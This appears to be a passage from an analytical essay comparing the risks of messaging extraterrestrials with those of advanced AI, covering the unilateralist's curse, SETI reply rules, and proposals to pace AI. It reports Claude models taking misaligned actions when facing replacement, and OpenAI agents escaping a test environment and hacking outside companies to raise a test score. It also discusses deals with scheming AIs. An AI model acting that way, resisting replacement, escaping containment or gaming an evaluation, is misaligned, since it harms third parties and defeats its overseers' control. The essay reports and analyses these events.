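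One of the company's reasons was safety. Some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. This is direct evidence that a threat to an AI can provoke the behaviour people fear, at least under test conditions, but it doesn't establish that preserving weights would prevent that behaviour. A stored model isn't running, so preservation wouldn't help a model with goals in the world unless somebody started it again.

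Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights resembles the ban on deletion that Salib and Goldstein think would be hard to believe. This promise is easier to believe than most because keeping the files costs so little that the company has hardly any reason to break it. Anthropic calls it a "small and low-cost first step". *Model weight preservation* calls it a good precedent but argues that the case for its direct benefits is weaker than it may seem. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* praises it and asks for practical ways to keep some access to old models. Its clearest benefit is that people will still have a model if they later conclude that they wronged it or need to study it.

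Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* makes the more ambitious proposal of paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves and cooperate. Its scenario is a company in March 2028 that has automated its software engineering, can't tell whether its current model is plotting against it, and is about to build a stronger one. A confession from the current model might help prevent a later one from taking over. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Linkpost*, expects that an AI powerful enough to take over would probably refuse such a deal. A weaker one might accept because it had no better option.

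The less an AI trusts people to keep a deal, the more they must offer it. Suppose an AI that rejects the deal takes over with probability *t* and otherwise gets nothing. If it thinks people will keep their promise with probability *k*, it should accept only a reward worth more than *t* / *k* of what a takeover would be worth to it. If *t* is 5 percent and *k* is 50 percent, the reward must be worth more than a tenth of a takeover. That might be easy to offer an AI with modest aims but impossible to offer one that wanted as much as it could get. If *t* were 60 percent and *k* stayed the same, no reward worth less than a takeover would be enough, though such a reward might be enough if the AI fully trusted people.

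*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, rather than deals that rely on long-term human promises. An AI would need less trust in humans to accept computing time today than a share of future wealth, though the computing time would also be worth less. Developers would have to verify the AI's side too, since the AI might admit to a minor fault and hide a serious one.

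It is also unclear whether present AIs want anything people could offer. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a deal needs someone who wants something, and that it is hard to discuss deals with AI without treating it as a person. Salib and Goldstein avoid the question of consciousness by looking only at behaviour, but their proposal still works only if the AI pursues goals consistently enough to respond to incentives.

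Safety testing can make it harder for AIs to trust developers. Developers often test a model by putting it in an invented situation to see whether it misbehaves. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect that an offer of payment is another test. Companies that want AIs to believe their offers may therefore need a channel for making offers that they never use to deceive, even when a false offer would make a useful experiment.

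## Who may take such a risk for everyone, and what rules exist?

Most precautions against a bad encounter fail if even one capable actor ignores them. One astronomer can send a powerful message, one amateur can run a program received from space, and one company can release an AI that its rivals would have kept confined. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that such acts happen too often even when everyone who could take them wants only what is best for humanity, a tendency they call the unilateralist's curse.

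### Why the most optimistic actor decides

Suppose an act would do more harm than good, but nobody knows this. Several actors each estimate its value independently, with errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, and each acts if its own estimate is positive. If *p* is the chance that one actor wrongly judges the act worthwhile, the chance that at least one of N actors does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

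The table shows the results when *p* is 5 percent. The last column gives the chance that more than half of the actors make the same mistake, which is what matters if they vote.

| Independent actors | Chance that someone acts | Chance that a majority is in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 99.4% | practically zero |

Nobody in this model is selfish or reckless. The average of many estimates tends to be accurate, but the highest one leads to action, and the more actors there are, the further it tends to be above the truth. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

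These figures apply only if the act is harmful, so the curse is not evidence that messaging is harmful. The figures also assume that each actor's errors are independent. If ten astronomers all rely on the same mistaken argument, they behave more like one actor, which makes it less likely that any of them will act but also makes a vote much less reliable.

The same problem arises when people disagree about values instead of facts. Ten people might agree that a message carries a 4 percent chance of disaster, and the one who minds risk least could still send it and expose the other nine to that risk. The danger also grows with the number of potential senders, even if none of them becomes less careful. If Brin is right that private individuals will soon own transmitters strong enough to send signals to other stars, that number could grow quickly.

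### Talking, adjusting or deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. One is for actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anybody acts. This helps, but people may not know who else could act, and many disagreements remain after a full discussion, as half a century of argument about messaging shows.

Actors who can't consult each other can at least require a higher estimated value before they act. The winner of an auction has often paid too much, because the winner is whoever made the highest estimate, so sensible bidders offer less than they think the item is worth. Someone about to act alone can similarly assume that everyone else's estimate was lower, and ask whether the act still looks worthwhile. In one example, a single actor should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four, where 1 is the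 typical size of an error. By this rule, Zaitsev should have treated the reluctance of other people with large dishes as evidence against his own judgment.

The remaining remedy is to let the group decide and go along with the result, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow an existing law or hold a vote. If a vote is impossible, each actor can imagine one and respect the likely result. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action, because tall people are no more optimistic than others.

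Holding a vote also requires deciding who may take part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who thought the act was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A vote among owners of interstellar transmitters or companies trying to build superintelligence would have this defect. Including everyone affected would be fairer, but most of the people a message might affect have not been born yet.

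The main objection to deferring to the group is that doing so can block good acts. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, gives other examples of people who defied those around them, including Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that opponents of an act should point to specific harms instead of citing a general rule.

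Bostrom and colleagues accept that defiance may have done more good than harm historically, though they suspect people remember the successes better. They also suggest widening the group whose judgment counts, since many Americans outside the government might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. But Ellsberg, Tubman and Schindler could not have endangered all of humanity by being wrong. Their examples support tolerating dissent more strongly than they support letting one person take an irreversible risk with everyone's future.

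Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks existing institutions already handle many such cases. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug does little damage, because later trials will probably reveal the side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. Messaging extraterrestrials relies on old technology, but hardly anyone regulates it and the feared catastrophe has no precedent.

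### The rules for contact

The main rules for contact come from the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental organization founded in 1960. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes their history. In 1989 the academy adopted a declaration on how scientists should verify a signal, share the news and consult internationally. In 1995 its SETI committee drafted a supplement about sending replies, and a United Nations committee on outer space received both documents in 2000. The SETI committee adopted a shorter declaration in 2010, written mainly for radio searches.

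Another revision began in 2022, and the drafters struggled over how strict to be about replies. Their October 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 text, and in August 2025 they offered a milder alternative for discussion. By September they had decided to tell scientists not to reply until international consultations had finished. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SETI committee approved the new declaration by a large majority in a vote that ended in January 2026. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that more than 350 researchers and practitioners had been part of the process. That appears to be the number of people the drafters invited to comment in August 2025, of whom only 30 filled in the main form.

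The seventh principle of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026) calls for the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies to consider whether to answer a confirmed signal and what to say, and states that "pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent". The academy left the procedure for these consultations to a separate agreement.

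A footnote to the declaration excludes messages sent before anyone has confirmed a detection. An astronomer who has found nothing may therefore transmit to any star, but should stay silent after finding a civilization. This makes some sense because a reply is far more likely to reach somebody, although its sender would also know more about the recipient. Someone could also evade the declaration by answering a promising signal before other astronomers had confirmed it, or by sending a message to a different star and denying that it was a reply.

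The academy's commitment to openness could make its rule on replies harder to uphold. Discoverers should promptly announce a confirmed detection and release the underlying data, which would normally include the signal's position in the sky, so anyone with a strong enough transmitter would know where to aim. Openness is still the better choice, because secrecy would prevent other astronomers from checking the discovery and would probably fail anyway. But unless somebody can enforce the rule on replies, openness leaves the decision to the least cautious transmitter owner.

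The declaration is voluntary and carries no penalties. Its drafters decided against having organizations sign it, preferring to treat it as the shared responsibility of the SETI community. It is written for researchers, although the next sender might be a company or an artist. Governments have some power over transmissions because they license radio transmitters, mainly to prevent interference. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, they are also responsible for both private and official activities in space, but the treaty contains no rule about messages to other civilizations. In practice, whoever controls the dish decides, as when Ukraine's space agency interrupted the first Cosmic Call.

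### A moratorium on messaging

To close the gap that the footnote leaves, opponents of messaging want nobody to transmit until a worldwide discussion has taken place. The unilateralist's curse strengthens their case, because without a moratorium the most optimistic sender decides for the whole planet. Little would be lost by waiting.

Vakoch's alternative, to let peer review decide, has a weakness that Armstrong noticed in another field. Scientists who altered flu viruses to study how they spread defended their work by citing internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Armstrong argues that such checks grew out of ordinary research and may not suit research that carries a small chance of an enormous disaster. Astronomers reviewing a message would have even less experience of the danger.

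Shostak's complaint that the discussion would never end in permission also has a mathematical basis. Suppose a message would be beneficial, ten bodies must all approve it, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 40 percent. If all 193 members of the United Nations had a veto, the chance would be above 99.99 percent. Bostrom and colleagues count such vetoes as another form of the curse. A majority vote would reduce both kinds of error, so critics should object more to a unanimity rule than to a moratorium itself.

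A moratorium would also restrain careful people more than careless ones. If nine out of ten potential senders complied, the chance of a harmful message would fall from 40 percent to 5 percent, provided that the remaining sender was no more optimistic than the others. But the people most likely to ignore a moratorium are those who are most confident that messages are safe, so the improvement would be smaller. A moratorium might still be worthwhile, because many senders need a public telescope, a licence or donations, and these would be harder to get if the moratorium were widely accepted.

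The biologists' moratorium that opponents of messaging cite as a model lasted less than a year, from mid-1974 to the Asilomar conference of February 1975, as Bostrom and colleagues recount. The biologists observing it wanted to resume their research, so they had a strong reason to reach an agreement, but many people calling for a moratorium on messaging would be content if it never ended. Biologists could also run risky experiments under containment, which is impossible with a message.

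A messaging moratorium would need a substitute for the biologists' impatience, such as a fixed term that only a majority could renew. This would also answer Haqq-Misra's objection to an open-ended pause. Even a short moratorium might delay a friendly reply, or help that humanity needs, but waiting a few years seems worthwhile for a decision that more people could accept.

### Proposals to pace AI

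Employees of leading AI developers have gone further than the advocates of messaging and asked for limits on their own work. In July 2026 they published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the US government that more than 1,200 of them signed. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

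Their worries had a practical basis. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September, and at the end of that month the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes its five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Outside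 evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve the next one. They also could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability unless their safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI. If each new model immediately speeds up work on its successor, people have less and less time to find faults before the next one arrives. A wait gives them a minimum amount of time, however fast the AI works. But Amodei's figure is the same for every model, and a more capable model may take longer to understand.

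On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to compare across models, but a model's danger also depends on what it can do with tools and how long it can work without supervision.

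The table compares these proposals with the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed that call, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What would loosen the restriction | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition (2025) | All development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
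| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Nothing yet | – | The tools are still to be developed |
| Amodei (November 2026) | Training, use and release of frontier models | The end of the wait, and matching gains in safety | Governments, by law |
| Altman and Brockman (November 2026) | How far AI may exceed human ability | Better safety methods and more capable people | Not specified |

Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI altogether. He calls it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. People who expect safe AI to take decades will find his waiting periods far too short. Supporters of a prohibition have to explain how a scientific consensus could form if a determined minority always disagreed, which is the veto problem again.

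David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes its own rules to its advantage. He argued that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but the makers of many small, customized models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Amodei's plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most of those small models would be exempt. Sacks's argument applies better to a start-up trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay the full cost of compliance before it had a large income.

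In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) does not oppose regulation, but he notes that Amodei's company is ahead in the race and asks whether the AI industry should police itself. If every company must wait 90 days at the same stage, the leader keeps its lead. This is a good reason for someone other than the companies to write the rules and check compliance. It doesn't justify having no rules, because a rule that benefits the company proposing it can still make everyone safer.

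Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers to let companies slow down voluntarily and to rely on product liability. Liability works well for harms like the hacking of an outside company, where there is somebody to sue and an amount to pay. It works poorly for catastrophes because a company can lose no more than it owns, so damages give it no further reason to avoid harm beyond that amount. After the worst outcomes, there would also be no court to award damages.

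### What competition changes

In the unilateralist's curse, everyone acts for the common good. AI developers also compete for money, staff and influence, so a company might continue even if it judged correctly that the work was too dangerous. For example, five companies might each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and each might consider falling behind as bad as 3 points of added risk. A company that stopped alone would lower the risk by only 2 points and fall behind, so it continues. If all five stopped together, the risk would fall by 10 points and none would fall behind.

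All five would be better off if they all stopped, but if pulling ahead is also worth 3 points, each would be tempted to cheat. So they need a way to check on each other and punish violations, which is why the employees asked for tools in their letter and why Amodei wants a law. An observatory that sends no message loses a little publicity and perhaps some research. In the same example, that loss would be close to zero, so even a tiny reduction in risk would justify staying silent, whatever other observatories did.

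A single AI company can still show restraint despite competition. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, and the difference roughly indicates how much competition limits what a company will do alone.

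Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of these steps, according to Parekh. Investors may have thought the delay cost little, or they may have expected new rules to hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, which would fit Sacks's suspicion.

Fear of a rival can also lead people who care only about the common good to abandon restraint. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible, and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he changed his mind because German scientists were probably working on such a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with starting the British atomic project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but by then others could continue the work without him.

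Amodei defends building AI in a somewhat similar way. He argues a careful company can reduce the overall risk by developing safety methods that others copy, and by attracting good staff so that competitors have to match its standards. He admits being ahead also speeds up the field. The argument may be right about Anthropic, but any company can apply it to itself. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but all five have a reason to keep building AI.

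The same reasoning applies between countries. By Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if they delayed progress by their full length, though the actual delay would probably be shorter because other work could continue. Amodei therefore combines his proposals with strict chip export controls and talks with China. If Chinese developers accepted similar waits, American companies could slow down without losing their lead, and the argument for racing would be much weaker.

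A confirmed signal from another civilization could bring some of this pressure to astronomy. The first person to answer would become famous, and governments might hope to learn something useful before their rivals. The consultations that the academy's declaration calls for could take years, but someone might be able to send a reply in an afternoon. Countries would find it easier to agree on a procedure now, while there is no signal to answer and so nothing to gain by breaking the agreement.
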